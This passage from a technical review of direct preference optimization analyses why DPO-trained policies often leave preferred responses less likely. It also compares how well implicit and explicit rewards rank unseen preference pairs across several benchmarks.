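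*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that trying to offset the fading weights by emphasising misranked pairs gave worse results than DPO, while emphasising correctly ranked pairs gave better ones. The paper trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with a DPO loss multiplied by a factor that depends on the predicted probability of the preferred response winning. Emphasising correctly ranked pairs raised Llama 3's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions, from 48.2% to 54.7%.

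Liu and colleagues present this as a response to the finding that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs, but they describe those pairs as ones the implicit reward ranked wrongly before training. No such pairs exist, because the implicit reward is zero for every response before training starts. Their weights are based on the implicit reward throughout, and they do not report the policy's ranking accuracy. The experiment gives reason to doubt that extra weight on misranked pairs improves a model's text, but it does not show whether such weight would correct more of the policy's ranking errors.

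### Whether keeping the order is a failure

The example with 70% agreement supports the objection that an accuracy of 42% need not be a failure, since even perfect training can leave a pair in the wrong order. Wills and colleagues likewise treat DPO as learning to compare probability ratios rather than raw probabilities.

Chen and colleagues used the formula above to calculate an idealised ranking accuracy, the accuracy a perfectly trained policy would reach given its reference model, $\beta$ and the raters' votes. They used AlpacaFarm because most datasets do not publish individual votes. Since they did not know $\beta$ for every model, they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. For Zephyr, the median idealised accuracy was 99%, while the measured accuracy was 42%. With length normalisation, the figures were 98% and 54%. Across the four preference-tuned models, measured accuracy was 19 to 59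 percentage points below the median idealised accuracy.

These gaps count against the objection, because by this calculation a perfect optimum would keep very few wrong orders. The calculation probably overstates what perfect training would achieve, though, because it assumes that the model learned from the same votes used to test it. Zephyr learned from other data, so part of the gap may come from generalisation or from disagreement between the two groups of raters.

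Four votes are also too few to estimate $\alpha$ well. When all four raters agreed, Chen and colleagues set the share preferring the winning response to 99.9%, to avoid dividing by zero. But if 75% of people prefer a response, four randomly chosen raters will all choose it 32% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, a share of 99.9% adds 69 to the difference in log-probability, while the true share of 75% would add only 11.

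The figures for whole responses are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Without ties, every winner has three or four of the four votes. At $\beta = 10$, the largest value tried, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's ratio of winner to loser probability by only 1.12 for three votes and by about 2 for four. Zephyr's accuracy before DPO was 41.5%, and its lowest reported idealised accuracy is 90%. For both figures to hold, the reference model would have to rank nearly half of all pairs wrongly by less than a factor of two. That is a log-probability gap of less than 0.7, which is very small for responses of ordinary length.

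The length-normalised figures have a different problem. DPO's loss uses the probability of the whole response, so a gain of 11 in the log-probability of a 200-token response raises its average per token by 0.055. The idealised calculation puts per-token averages directly into the formula, which in effect adds the full 11 to the average and makes almost any error look easy to correct.

Yang and colleagues' measurements on a newer model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, allow a rough alternative estimate. They found that the reference model's log-probability differences on a set of preference pairs had a standard deviation of 46.7. If these differences are roughly normally distributed, their figures imply that the model starts with about 46% of pairs in the wrong order. If 75% of raters agreed with the label on each pair, a policy trained perfectly with $\beta = 0.1$ would still have about 37% of pairs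 in the wrong order, having corrected only one in five of the original errors. Much of what looks like failure at this value of $\beta$ may therefore be the correct result of optimizing the objective.

The same reasoning does not explain Zephyr's small improvement if the model was trained with the $\beta$ of 0.01 that Liu and colleagues adopt as its official setting. At that value, 75% agreement adds 110 to the difference in log-probability, enough to correct nearly any pair. Weaker agreement would often be enough too. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, cites human agreement of only 59 to 68% with the labels in UltraFeedback. If one treats those figures as the share of raters behind a typical label, perfect training would add between 36 and 75 at $\beta = 0.01$, but only between 4 and 8 at $\beta = 0.1$. In practice, DPO raised Zephyr's accuracy on AlpacaFarm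 by 0.6 percentage points. Even if the idealised 99% is too high, so small an improvement leaves the model far from a perfect optimum at this setting.

The training runs on Anthropic's dialogues are harder to judge because each pair has only one label. The Llama 2 runs used $\beta = 0.1$, and annotators often disagree about these dialogues, so some of the uncorrected pairs would probably keep their order even under perfect training on the raters' true preferences. But with only one label per pair, the loss used in training keeps pushing every pair towards the labelled order. The pairs stayed in the wrong order because training stopped early, when fitting the labels more closely began to worsen predictions on held-out pairs.

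The objection is right that low policy ranking accuracy does not prove the implicit reward is poor. It does show that DPO, as people normally run it, moves the policy by less than the typical gap between two responses under the reference model. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a stronger reference model or using versions of DPO that collect new pairs from the policy as it changes.

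### When the policy cannot represent the right order

In the cases so far, the implicit reward could be right while the policy's order was wrong. Both are wrong in the earlier three-response example, where the policy has too few parameters to represent the true rewards. Gopalan and colleagues also work through this example numerically. Subtracting 1 from each reward, which changes no preference, gives true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1.

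The implicit rewards of the three responses are then $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0, plus a constant that doesn't matter. The first two are mirror images, so the policy can never treat both as better than the third. Comparisons of the first response with the third pull $\theta$ up, the other comparisons pull it down, and the result depends on how many there are of each:

| Method | Comparisons of 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 1 and 3 | Final probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 | Average reward |
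|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |
| DPO | 10, 10, 10 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.20 |

With unbalanced comparisons, DPO makes the best response the least likely. The implicit reward ties on all 60 comparisons before training and predicts the majority's choice in 50 of them afterward, but the average reward of the policy's responses falls by a tenth. With balanced comparisons, DPO makes the best response the most likely. It still makes the worst response more likely than the second best, as any policy of this form must if it favours the second response.

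Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a separate adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data, so that the rewards can fit preferences that the policy alone cannot represent. Without restrictions, these numbers could fit all the labels and the policy would learn nothing, so AuxDPO penalises them unless they belong to a particular set of adjustments. Adding an adjustment from this set to the true reward would not change the policy found by RLHF, at least when $\beta$ is large enough to keep that policy close to the reference model. The extra numbers fit the part of the reward that the policy cannot act on, and the policy's parameters fit the rest.

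Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. They scored a pair as correct if the model gave the chosen response the higher likelihood, so their results also show whether the earlier finding about policy ranking accuracy holds for newer models. The test pairs came from RewardBench 2 and from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer served as the chosen response.

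The results depend heavily on the training data. After training on UltraFeedback, DPO's accuracy on the two test sets changed by −8% to +14% relative to the starting model, while AuxDPO's rose by 13 to 43%. When the training and test pairs came from the same dataset, DPO raised accuracy by 40 to 77%, and AuxDPO by 46 to 86%.

These last gains for DPO are much larger than any in the earlier experiments. One likely reason is that the labels are clearer. An answer to a multiple-choice question is right or wrong, whereas people often disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better. Multiple-choice answers are also short, which should keep the reference model's errors small. Both explanations fit the formulas above and Chen and colleagues' observation that the pairs that were easy to learn tended to be short and less ambiguously labelled. DPO can evidently correct many orders under favourable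 conditions, but the usual preference datasets do not provide those conditions.

It is less clear that AuxDPO outperforms DPO because it fixes the problem it was designed for. The advantage was large when Gopalan and colleagues trained only the model's last layer or a small set of added parameters, which supports this explanation because having too few parameters should do the most harm there. But the extra number AuxDPO fits for each training response could also absorb errors from mislabelled pairs, which would help a model of any size. The experiments do not separate the two effects.

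### Better than the reference model, but still in the wrong order

Yang and colleagues study pairs like the one in the earlier worked example, which the implicit reward ranks correctly but the policy does not. They say such policies lie in an "undesirable solution space", because the loss has fallen but the model still favours the response that people reject. In their terms, DPO achieves a relative advantage over the reference model instead of absolute agreement with human preferences.

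They estimate that for 45.5% of pairs, even the optimal policy for Llama 3 8B Instruct would leave the preferred response less likely at $\beta = 0.1$. This estimate assumes very weak preferences. On average, the rewards they used would add only 0.20 to the difference in log-probability, which corresponds to 50.5% of raters preferring the better response. The rough calculation above, which assumes 75% agreement, would still leave 37% of pairs in the wrong order.

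The claim that DPO and RLHF are not equivalent when such pairs exist rests on a proof that takes the optimal RLHF policy, raises the probability of the preferred response slightly, and shows that the DPO loss falls. But the proof counts only the raters who chose that response. When 70% of raters choose one response and 30% the other, the minority's labels increase the loss as the majority's response becomes more likely, and the two effects cancel exactly at the RLHF optimum. Without the minority's labels, the loss would also fall on pairs that the optimal policy ranks correctly, so the same argument would show that DPO and RLHF are never equivalent. The proof does describe training on a single label per pair, where there are no opposing labels. But the difference between DPO and RLHF then comes from the missing labels, not from the quality of the reference model.

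Their experiments come closest to repeating the earlier training runs on a newer model. They deliberately worsened Llama 3 8B Instruct by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, which left 53%, 57% and 60% of pairs in the wrong order. They then ran DPO on the remaining data. The share of pairs that had improved on the reference model but were still in the wrong order rose at first, then fell as some of them reached the right order, though many stopped just short of it. These results agree with the findings on Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2, but the reference models were worse than anyone would normally choose.

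As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimization. (They abbreviate it to CPO, but it is unrelated to the contrastive method of that name.) It subtracts a margin from the quantity inside DPO's sigmoid, so that the loss and its gradient stay large for longer:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\left(\beta(\Delta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}) - \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

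A large enough $\gamma$ guarantees that the optimal policy ranks every training pair correctly. But taken literally, the formula is unusable on text of normal length. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the value in the experiments, a response with a probability of $10^{-51}$ would produce a margin of about $2.5 \times 10^{50}$. The experiments presumably used a rescaled probability instead.

In those experiments, most pairs reached the right order with the new loss, and the models also wrote better text. Starting from the three worsened reference models, the new loss achieved length-controlled win rates of 24 to 28% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15 to 17% for DPO. Starting from the normal reference model, it led by much less, 26.6% to 25.1%. Different judge models scored the worsened and normal cases, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared to measure how much DPO lost by starting from a worse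 reference model.

Another comparison suggests that correct ranking alone does not explain the better text. Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler change to DPO, which treats $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ as zero whenever the reference model ranks a pair incorrectly. The loss on such a pair then stays above 0.693 until the policy ranks it correctly, so this version also trains directly for correct ranking. Its win rate was 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for constrained preference optimization under the same judge.

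## How the implicit reward compares with explicit reward models on unseen pairs

A DPO-trained model can have an accurate implicit reward even if it still gives many rejected responses a higher probability than the preferred ones. Anyone who wants to score new text with such a model needs to know how accurate that reward is on pairs outside the training data, and whether an explicit reward model trained on the same data would be more accurate. A fair comparison requires both rewards to start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs, and few published scores meet that condition.

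### Training both rewards on the same pairs

Lin and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward by training an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting model on the same preference pairs. They used three instruction-tuned starting models, Google's Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B and a version of Mistral 7B. They trained each separately on UltraFeedback, Anthropic's dialogues, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds.

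They then measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset (in distribution) and on five other datasets (out of distribution). The five were the two training datasets that the model had not seen, plus Nectar, WebGPT and OpenAI's collection of summaries. Nectar contains chat prompts with responses ranked by GPT-4, and WebGPT contains answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

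| Starting model | Training pairs | Implicit, same dataset | Explicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Chatbot Arena | 74.6% | 75.3% | 59.2% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 2B | Anthropic's dialogues | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8% | 77.5% | 62.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 7B | Chatbot Arena | 81.2% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
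| Gemma 7B | Anthropic's dialogues | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9% | 82.5% | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Chatbot Arena | 81.1% | 78.8% | 62.6% | 64.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Anthropic's dialogues | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7% | 81.6% | 66.4% | 69.2% |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, neither the implicit nor the explicit reward is better overall. Each leads in four of the nine rows, and they tie in the ninth. Lin and colleagues found the explicit reward ahead in 52% of comparisons between individual runs, which would be 14 of the 27 runs. On the other datasets, the explicit reward leads in every row, by 1.0 to 4.9 percentage points, and was ahead in more than 90% of the comparisons.

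Both rewards average about 77% accuracy in distribution. On the other datasets, the explicit reward averages 66.3% and the implicit reward 63.5%, a difference of 2.8 points, which Lin and colleagues round to 3%. Accuracy drops by about 10 points for the explicit reward and about 13 for the implicit reward, so most of the drop is common to both.

For Gemma 7B trained on Chatbot Arena, the explicit reward leads by 1.0 point outside the training dataset, but this could easily be chance, since the explicit reward's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.1 points across the three seeds. Mistral 7B trained on Anthropic's dialogues provides stronger evidence, with a lead of 4.9 points and standard deviations of 1.5 points for the implicit reward and 0.1 for the explicit one.

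The experiment compares two sensible recipes, and a different $\beta$ or a shorter DPO run might also have changed the size of the gap. Lin and colleagues tuned both methods on UltraFeedback and picked the settings with the highest in-distribution accuracy. They trained the explicit reward for one pass through the data, and DPO for two passes with $\beta = 0.03$. The twelve DPO settings they list all scored between 78.1% and 80.5% in distribution, so several were almost as good as the winner, and any of these could have done better or worse on unfamiliar data.

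### Results by test dataset

For Gemma 2B, Lin and colleagues also give results for each test dataset. The table shows the explicit reward's lead in percentage points, with a negative number where the implicit reward was more accurate:

| Training pairs | UltraFeedback | Anthropic's dialogues | Chatbot Arena | Nectar | WebGPT | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | −0.8 | +1.8 | – | −1.0 | +0.4 | +3.5 |
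| Anthropic's dialogues | +3.8 | – | +4.7 | +5.0 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| UltraFeedback | – | +1.2 | +3.2 | +4.3 | +4.9 | +1.8 |

The implicit reward leads in four of the fifteen cases, by at most 1.3 points, while the explicit reward leads by up to 5.0 points in the others. Lin and colleagues report a maximum loss of 7% for the implicit reward across their experiments, so this breakdown doesn't include the worst case. The explicit reward wins only 73% of the cases here, well below 90%, probably because the 90% figure counts each run's average over the five datasets.

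These fifteen differences average 2.1 points, compared with 3.7 calculated from the Gemma 2B rows of the first table. The two sets of results also differ slightly on in-distribution accuracy, so the breakdown may come from different runs. The explicit reward is ahead on average in both, but a difference of one or two points on a single dataset means little.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward suffers most when the test data differ heavily from the training data. They cite the large gaps on Nectar and Chatbot Arena after training on Anthropic's dialogues. They also cite the implicit reward's small lead on Nectar after training on Chatbot Arena, since both are chat datasets. The other results in the table fit this explanation less well. Summaries are very different from Anthropic's dialogues, yet the implicit reward was more accurate on them. Nectar takes some of its prompts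 from UltraFeedback and Anthropic's dialogues, yet the implicit reward fell furthest behind on Nectar after training on those two datasets.

The pattern is irregular partly because a gap can only be large if at least one reward transfers well. After training on Anthropic's dialogues, the implicit reward ranked 56.5% of the summary pairs correctly and the explicit reward 55.2%. Neither is far above the 50% expected from guessing, so their difference is weak evidence of which generalises better. Pairs from a different source are also not always harder to rank. The explicit reward trained on UltraFeedback scored 74.4% on Chatbot Arena, slightly higher than the 74.1% of the one trained on Chatbot Arena itself.

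### Changing only the prompts or only the responses

Moving from one preference dataset to another changes the topics, the models that wrote the responses, and often the raters together. Lin and colleagues separate two kinds of distribution shift. In a prompt shift, the test prompts come from a different distribution than the training prompts. In a response shift, the prompts come from the same distribution, but the responses do not.

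Both shifts arise in ordinary use. A prompt shift occurs, for example, when a developer trains a reward on general chat and then uses it to score answers to programming questions. A response shift occurs when a new model answers the same prompts, or when the policy changes during training and its responses start to differ from those in the original pairs. Response shift is therefore hard to avoid when a reward guides further training, even if the prompts stay the same.

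To test prompt shift, Lin and colleagues trained both rewards on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The same group of people had labelled both sets of summaries, so a change of raters cannot explain a loss of accuracy. To test response shift, they trained on UltraFeedback and kept its validation prompts, but generated new responses with two versions of Llama 3 8B: Meta's instruction-tuned model and one that had gone through several rounds of DPO. GPT-4 then chose between the new responses, following the procedure used to build UltraFeedback.

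The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one under both shifts, so inconsistent labels between datasets are unlikely to be the only cause of the gap in the broader experiment. But the controlled tests used only Gemma 2B, the smallest of the three models, and each shift had a single training dataset. The prompt test also can't completely isolate the effect of changing the prompts, because summaries of news articles differ in content from summaries of Reddit posts, so the responses change too. The response test isolates its variable better because the prompts stay the same.

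Razin and colleagues also report that implicit rewards often generalise worse than explicit ones, in experiments designed to find out why.

### Matched comparisons that favour the implicit reward

Lin and colleagues also tested their Gemma 2B models on RewardBench, whose pairs cover chat, safety and reasoning. After training on UltraFeedback or Anthropic's dialogues, the explicit reward was better by 5.7 and 6.9 points. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward won by 3.8:

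| Reward, trained on Chatbot Arena | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 95.8% | 37.5% | 33.3% | 73.6% | 60.1% |
| Explicit | 89.6% | 35.9% | 37.7% | 62.0% | 56.3% |

They suggest that the implicit reward benefited because two of the four sections contain chat, like its training data. But those sections account for only about half of its lead. The largest difference is in reasoning, where pairs contrast correct code or mathematics with faulty versions, and the implicit reward is 11.6 points better. After training on UltraFeedback, however, it was 11.2 points worse in reasoning, so this advantage is not general. Both rewards score well below 50% on hard chat and safety, so neither would be a reliable judge.

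The main evidence against a general advantage for explicit rewards comes from *RM-Bench*. It compares DPO models and explicit reward models from the Tülu 2.5 family, trained on four preference datasets. The implicit reward is more accurate in all four cases:

| Training pairs | Implicit reward | Explicit reward | Probability under the DPO policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues | 62.1% | 60.1% | 54.4% |
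| Stack Exchange answers | 59.9% | 56.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 58.8% | 54.1% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 57.5% | 52.2% | 47.8% |

The implicit reward leads by 3.8 points on average, more than the explicit reward's average lead in the experiments on Gemma and Mistral. *RM-Bench* attributes the implicit reward's lead to the reference model, because accuracy falls sharply when the score leaves that model out. But that drop does not explain why the implicit reward beats a separately trained explicit reward.

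The kind of test may matter more. *RM-Bench* has 1,327 prompts, and the rejected response usually contains a specific fault, such as a false statement, a bug or a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote nearly all of the responses, so a reward cannot score well just by favouring the stronger model's writing. Each response comes in three versions (short, long, and long with Markdown formatting), and the benchmark compares every version of the correct response with every version of the wrong one. A reward that favours long, well-formatted text will therefore misrank pairs in which the wrong response is longer or more heavily formatted. The same bias often helps on ordinary preference data, because raters tend to like longer answers.

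An explicit reward could thus score higher on preference datasets and lower on *RM-Bench* if it had learned more about style than the implicit reward. This would reconcile the two results, but the comparison cannot confirm it because it reports only overall averages. The scores are also low. An explicit reward at 52.2% is close to guessing, so beating it by five points is a modest achievement. The comparison also uses only one released model of each type per dataset, with no repeated runs to show how much the scores would vary.

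The results for Chatbot Arena agree across the two studies. The implicit reward had its only win on RewardBench with Gemma 2B, and its largest lead on *RM-Bench*, when trained on Chatbot Arena. For Anthropic's dialogues, the explicit reward was well ahead on RewardBench, but the implicit reward was slightly ahead on *RM-Bench*.

### DPO models on RewardBench

Public benchmarks cover many more models, and DPO-trained models usually rank below the best explicit ones. Lambert and colleagues divide RewardBench into four sections of carefully chosen pairs (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) and a fifth with test data from older preference datasets. The fifth counts half as much as each of the others in the overall score. Averaging the first four separately shows how much of the difference comes from the older data:

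| Model | Type of reward | Average of four main sections | Older datasets | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM Llama 3 8B | Explicit | 90.8 | 74.3 | 89.0 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | Explicit | 79.8 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | Implicit | 81.0 | 48.4 | 77.4 |
| Tülu 2 70B | Implicit | 79.0 | 52.8 | 76.1 |
| Tülu 2 7B | Implicit | 74.7 | 47.7 | 71.7 |

StableLM 2 beats RM-Mistral on the main sections but falls behind overall because it scores no better than guessing on the older datasets. Lambert and colleagues conclude that DPO models fail to generalise to those datasets, and that scores on the rest of their benchmark make DPO look better than it is. Enlarging Tülu 2 from 7 to 70 billion parameters raised its score on the older datasets by only about 5 points, leaving it more than 20 points behind a 7-billion-parameter explicit reward model.

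A gap this large is hard to attribute to the type of reward. The older datasets include Anthropic's dialogues and OpenAI's summaries, which Lin and colleagues also used as outside tests. When both rewards came from Gemma 2B and were trained on the same pairs, the explicit reward scored between 1.3 points below and 3.5 points above the implicit reward on those two datasets. Most of the gap on RewardBench must come from something else, unless implicit rewards do much worse with the larger models on its leaderboard.

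Training data may partly explain why some explicit models score high on the older datasets. Lambert and colleagues note that some of these models, such as UltraRM, had trained on other pairs from the same sources, which makes the test in-distribution for them. This is not the full explanation, because the Starling reward models had not trained on those sources, and the 34-billion-parameter version still scored 71.4.

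A DPO model's score can also drop when evaluators are unsure which reference model to use. Some developers of DPO models, including Mixtral and the Qwen chat models, do not clearly document the reference they used. When Lambert and colleagues tried scoring with a similar but incorrect one, accuracy fell to near chance. When they left the reference model out entirely, the average scores of 14 DPO models fell by between 4.5 and 18 points. On the chat section, however, the three Qwen models differed from the rest, and their scores rose by 25 to 36 points without the reference. The benchmark may have paired them with the wrong reference model, in which case their low original chat scores reflect a scoring mistake and are weak evidence of what DPO learned.

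### DPO models on RMGAP

The gap between the leading explicit models and DPO models is also large on *RMGAP*, a newer benchmark from May 2026. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the best explicit reward model among the 24 configurations tested, ranks 70.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B and 54.5% for Zephyr 7B. An explicit reward model from the Tülu 3 family, built on the same Llama 3.1 8B backbone as the Tülu 3 DPO model, scores 62.7%.

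The last comparison is the most informative because the two models share a backbone, and the gap falls by half, from 14.6 points to 7.3. The models may still differ in training pairs, starting checkpoints and settings. Explicit reward models are not reliably better on this benchmark. RM-Mistral 7B, which did well on the older datasets in RewardBench, scores 50.0%, below both DPO models.

*RMGAP* also tests an unusual skill, which is matching a response's style to the prompt. Each item has four responses to the same request in different styles, and four prompts, each of which makes a different response the best choice. In an item about the definition of armed robbery, a prompt about preparing legal documents calls for a short, formal response, while one about a safety workshop for teenagers calls for a long, casual one.

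Because of this design, a reward that ignored the prompt would score exactly 50% on pairs. If it always preferred response A to response B, it would be right under A's prompt and wrong under B's. It would also pick the best of the four responses 25% of the time. The Tülu DPO model's scores are not much higher, at 55.4% and 31.1% respectively, so its implicit reward is only weakly sensitive to the style a prompt requests.

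Instability does not seem to explain the DPO models' low scores on *RMGAP*. When the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning, the two models ranked all four responses the same way in 55.9% and 58.8% of cases, about as often as the Skywork model (58.0%). A reward can be bad at following stated preferences and still be useful for ordinary judgements of quality, so a low score on *RMGAP* does not contradict a higher one on RewardBench.

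### What moves a benchmark score besides the type of reward

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. For most questions, a reward must score the one correct response above three others. The paper reports no implicit reward scores. Its figure of 60.3 for the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B measures the average quality of the model's own answers on nine tasks, so it cannot be compared with the reward models' accuracies.

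The paper is useful here for another reason. Malik and colleagues trained 120 explicit reward models while varying the starting model, the preference data and the training settings. Since every one of these has the same type of reward, their scores show how far the other factors can move a benchmark result:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model: Llama 3.1 8B before or after instruction tuning | Preference data | 64.9 | 72.8 |
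| Preference data: Tülu pairs alone or with Skywork pairs | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 73.3 |
| Learning rate and number of passes | Tülu 3 8B and Tülu pairs | 49.8 | 63.5 |

For the first two rows, Malik and colleagues report the best model they found for each combination, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the differences. Each of the three factors changes the score by 8 to 14 points, several times the average gap that Lin and colleagues measured between reward types. The effect also varies by subject. For reward models built on Tülu 3 8B, replacing the Tülu pairs with the Skywork pairs raised accuracy at spotting off-topic answers from 71.3% to 93.7%, but lowered accuracy at spotting factual errors from 74.3% to 62.9%.

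Malik and colleagues trained explicit reward models from the supervised fine-tuned and DPO versions of Tülu 3 8B. With the same preference data, the best from each scored 68.2 and 68.7 respectively, so starting from the DPO version made almost no difference. These scores don't measure the DPO model's implicit reward, which might have been much better or worse.

The models also differ in purpose. Developers of explicit reward models choose data and settings to make rankings accurate, and may check their progress on the same benchmarks that later rank the models. DPO models on the leaderboards are mostly chatbots, whose developers chose the data and when to stop training based on how well the models write. Part of the 14.6-point lead of Skywork's reward model over Tülu's chatbot reflects this difference. The leaderboards are still useful for choosing between a released reward model and a released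 DPO model as a judge, and they show the best explicit reward models clearly ahead.

### How large and how general the gap is

The best estimate is that using an implicit rather than an explicit reward, with all else equal, lowers accuracy on unfamiliar preference data by about 3 percentage points, though the difference varies widely between cases. In the experiments on Gemma and Mistral, the explicit rewards scored 16.3 points above the 50% expected from guessing on outside datasets, and the implicit rewards scored 13.5 points above it. By this measure, the implicit reward loses about a sixth of the explicit reward's ability to generalize to new data.

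It is unclear whether the gap shrinks in larger models. For Gemma, it fell from an average of 3.7 points with 2 billion parameters to 1.4 with 7 billion, but it was 3.2 for Mistral, which also has 7 billion. Lin and colleagues did not test anything larger. In *RM-Bench*, the implicit reward did better than the explicit one for Tülu models with 13 billion parameters, but the test was also of a different kind, so size may not explain the result.

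The type of task also limits the conclusion. The three training datasets behind the 3-point estimate contain English chat and general instructions, and the controlled prompt test adds summaries. Lin and colleagues note that they did not train on code generation or reasoning. In those areas, one response is often objectively correct, and the implicit reward has produced both its best and some of its worst results relative to the explicit reward.

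Within these limits, the starting model matters more than the type of reward. Gemma 7B's implicit reward averaged 66.1% on outside datasets, compared with 64.0% for Gemma 2B's explicit reward. A developer who already has a DPO-trained model may therefore do better with its implicit reward than with a new explicit reward built on a much smaller model. When the starting models are the same size, an explicit reward is usually the safer choice for unfamiliar chat data, and training one takes little extra compute at this scale. On roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, Lin and colleagues trained an explicit reward on one A100 GPU in about 12 hours from a 2-billion-parameter model and 36 hours from a 7-billion-parameter model. DPO took about twice as long because it made two passes through the data.

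## Why the implicit reward generalises differently

When an implicit and an explicit reward share a starting model, training pairs and loss, any consistent difference in how accurately they rank unfamiliar responses must come from how each one turns the model's internal computations into a score. One proposed explanation is that a model with an implicit reward also has to write responses, and writing well is harder than judging. Another is that an implicit reward depends too much on the particular tokens in a response. The second explanation has considerably stronger evidence, but it does not explain why implicit rewards sometimes do better on mathematics and code.

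### Writing well is harder than judging

An explicit reward model only has to score responses, whereas raising a response's implicit reward means making the model more likely to write it, at least relative to the reference model. Scoring a response can be easier than writing it, just as a completed sudoku is easier to check than to solve. If good responses are hard to learn to write, the implicit reward might therefore be less accurate than an explicit one.

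The idea first appeared as a conjecture in *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which trained a chat model on its own responses, labelled by a preference model instead of human raters. The paper suggests that these labels help because a reward model usually generalises better than a policy. It cites a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters whose labels helped a chat model reach a length-controlled win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2. However, this example doesn't compare implicit with explicit rewards.

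*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method on a similar hypothesis, that when preference data are scarce, a model can learn to assess responses more easily than to produce them. The method trains a judge on a small number of trusted labels, and the judge then labels many more of the policy's responses for DPO. On three of four synthetic tasks, this reached a higher reward than using the trusted labels to train only the policy, or reached the same reward with fewer trusted labels.

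However, Singhal and colleagues got similar results overall when they replaced the explicit reward model with a separate DPO-trained judge that had seen the same trusted labels. Using the policy as its own judge worked worse on most tasks, which they attribute mainly to noisy labels feeding back into the judge. These results favour separating the judge from the policy, but they give little reason to think an implicit reward makes a poor judge.

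A smaller test did favour explicit rewards. Singhal and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on 50 new preference pairs from an early stage of policy training, then tested them on responses from slightly later. The explicit reward's accuracy rose by 2 to 8 percentage points on the three tasks, while the implicit reward's did not change. The researchers describe this as initial evidence. The models used for these tasks had only 125 million parameters, and the implicit reward's accuracy may have stayed the same because the training steps were too small for the DPO model.

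*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, argues that DPO generalises less well because it learns to generate instead of to discriminate. It also argues that fitting the DPO objective requires a larger model, and that large vocabularies make learning inefficient because most of their tokens are rare.

### Ranking correctly without generating correctly

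Razin and colleagues show that accurate ranking does not require good generation. They call a reward a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct response to a prompt at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. To build such a reward, take any reference model, multiply its probability for each correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, and rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. The implicit reward of the new policy is then exactly $\delta$ higher for correct responses than for incorrect ones, so it ranks every such pair correctly. But the policy's total probability of giving a correct response has risen by a limited factor:

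$$\pi(C \mid x) \le e^{\delta/\beta}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C \mid x)$$

Here $C$ is the set of correct responses. If $\beta$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, the factor is about 2.7. A model that initially had a one in a billion chance of solving a problem would still have less than a three in a billion chance, even though its implicit reward would be 100% accurate.

The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that DPO training will find it. The bound also becomes weak when the margin $\delta$ is large compared with $\beta$. A verifier must multiply the odds of a correct response by at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$, because the ratio of new to old probability has to be that much higher for every correct response than for any incorrect one. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value in Razin and colleagues' experiments, this factor is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for a margin of 0.5. A model with that margin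 over every incorrect response would have to become good at generating correct ones, unless they were extremely improbable at the start.

The original explanation still fails. Ranking accuracy depends only on whether the margin is positive, however small it is, and DPO sets margins only between responses in the data. Training can therefore shift probability to text that appears in no training pair, so that the model ranks the pairs correctly but can't write the correct answers.

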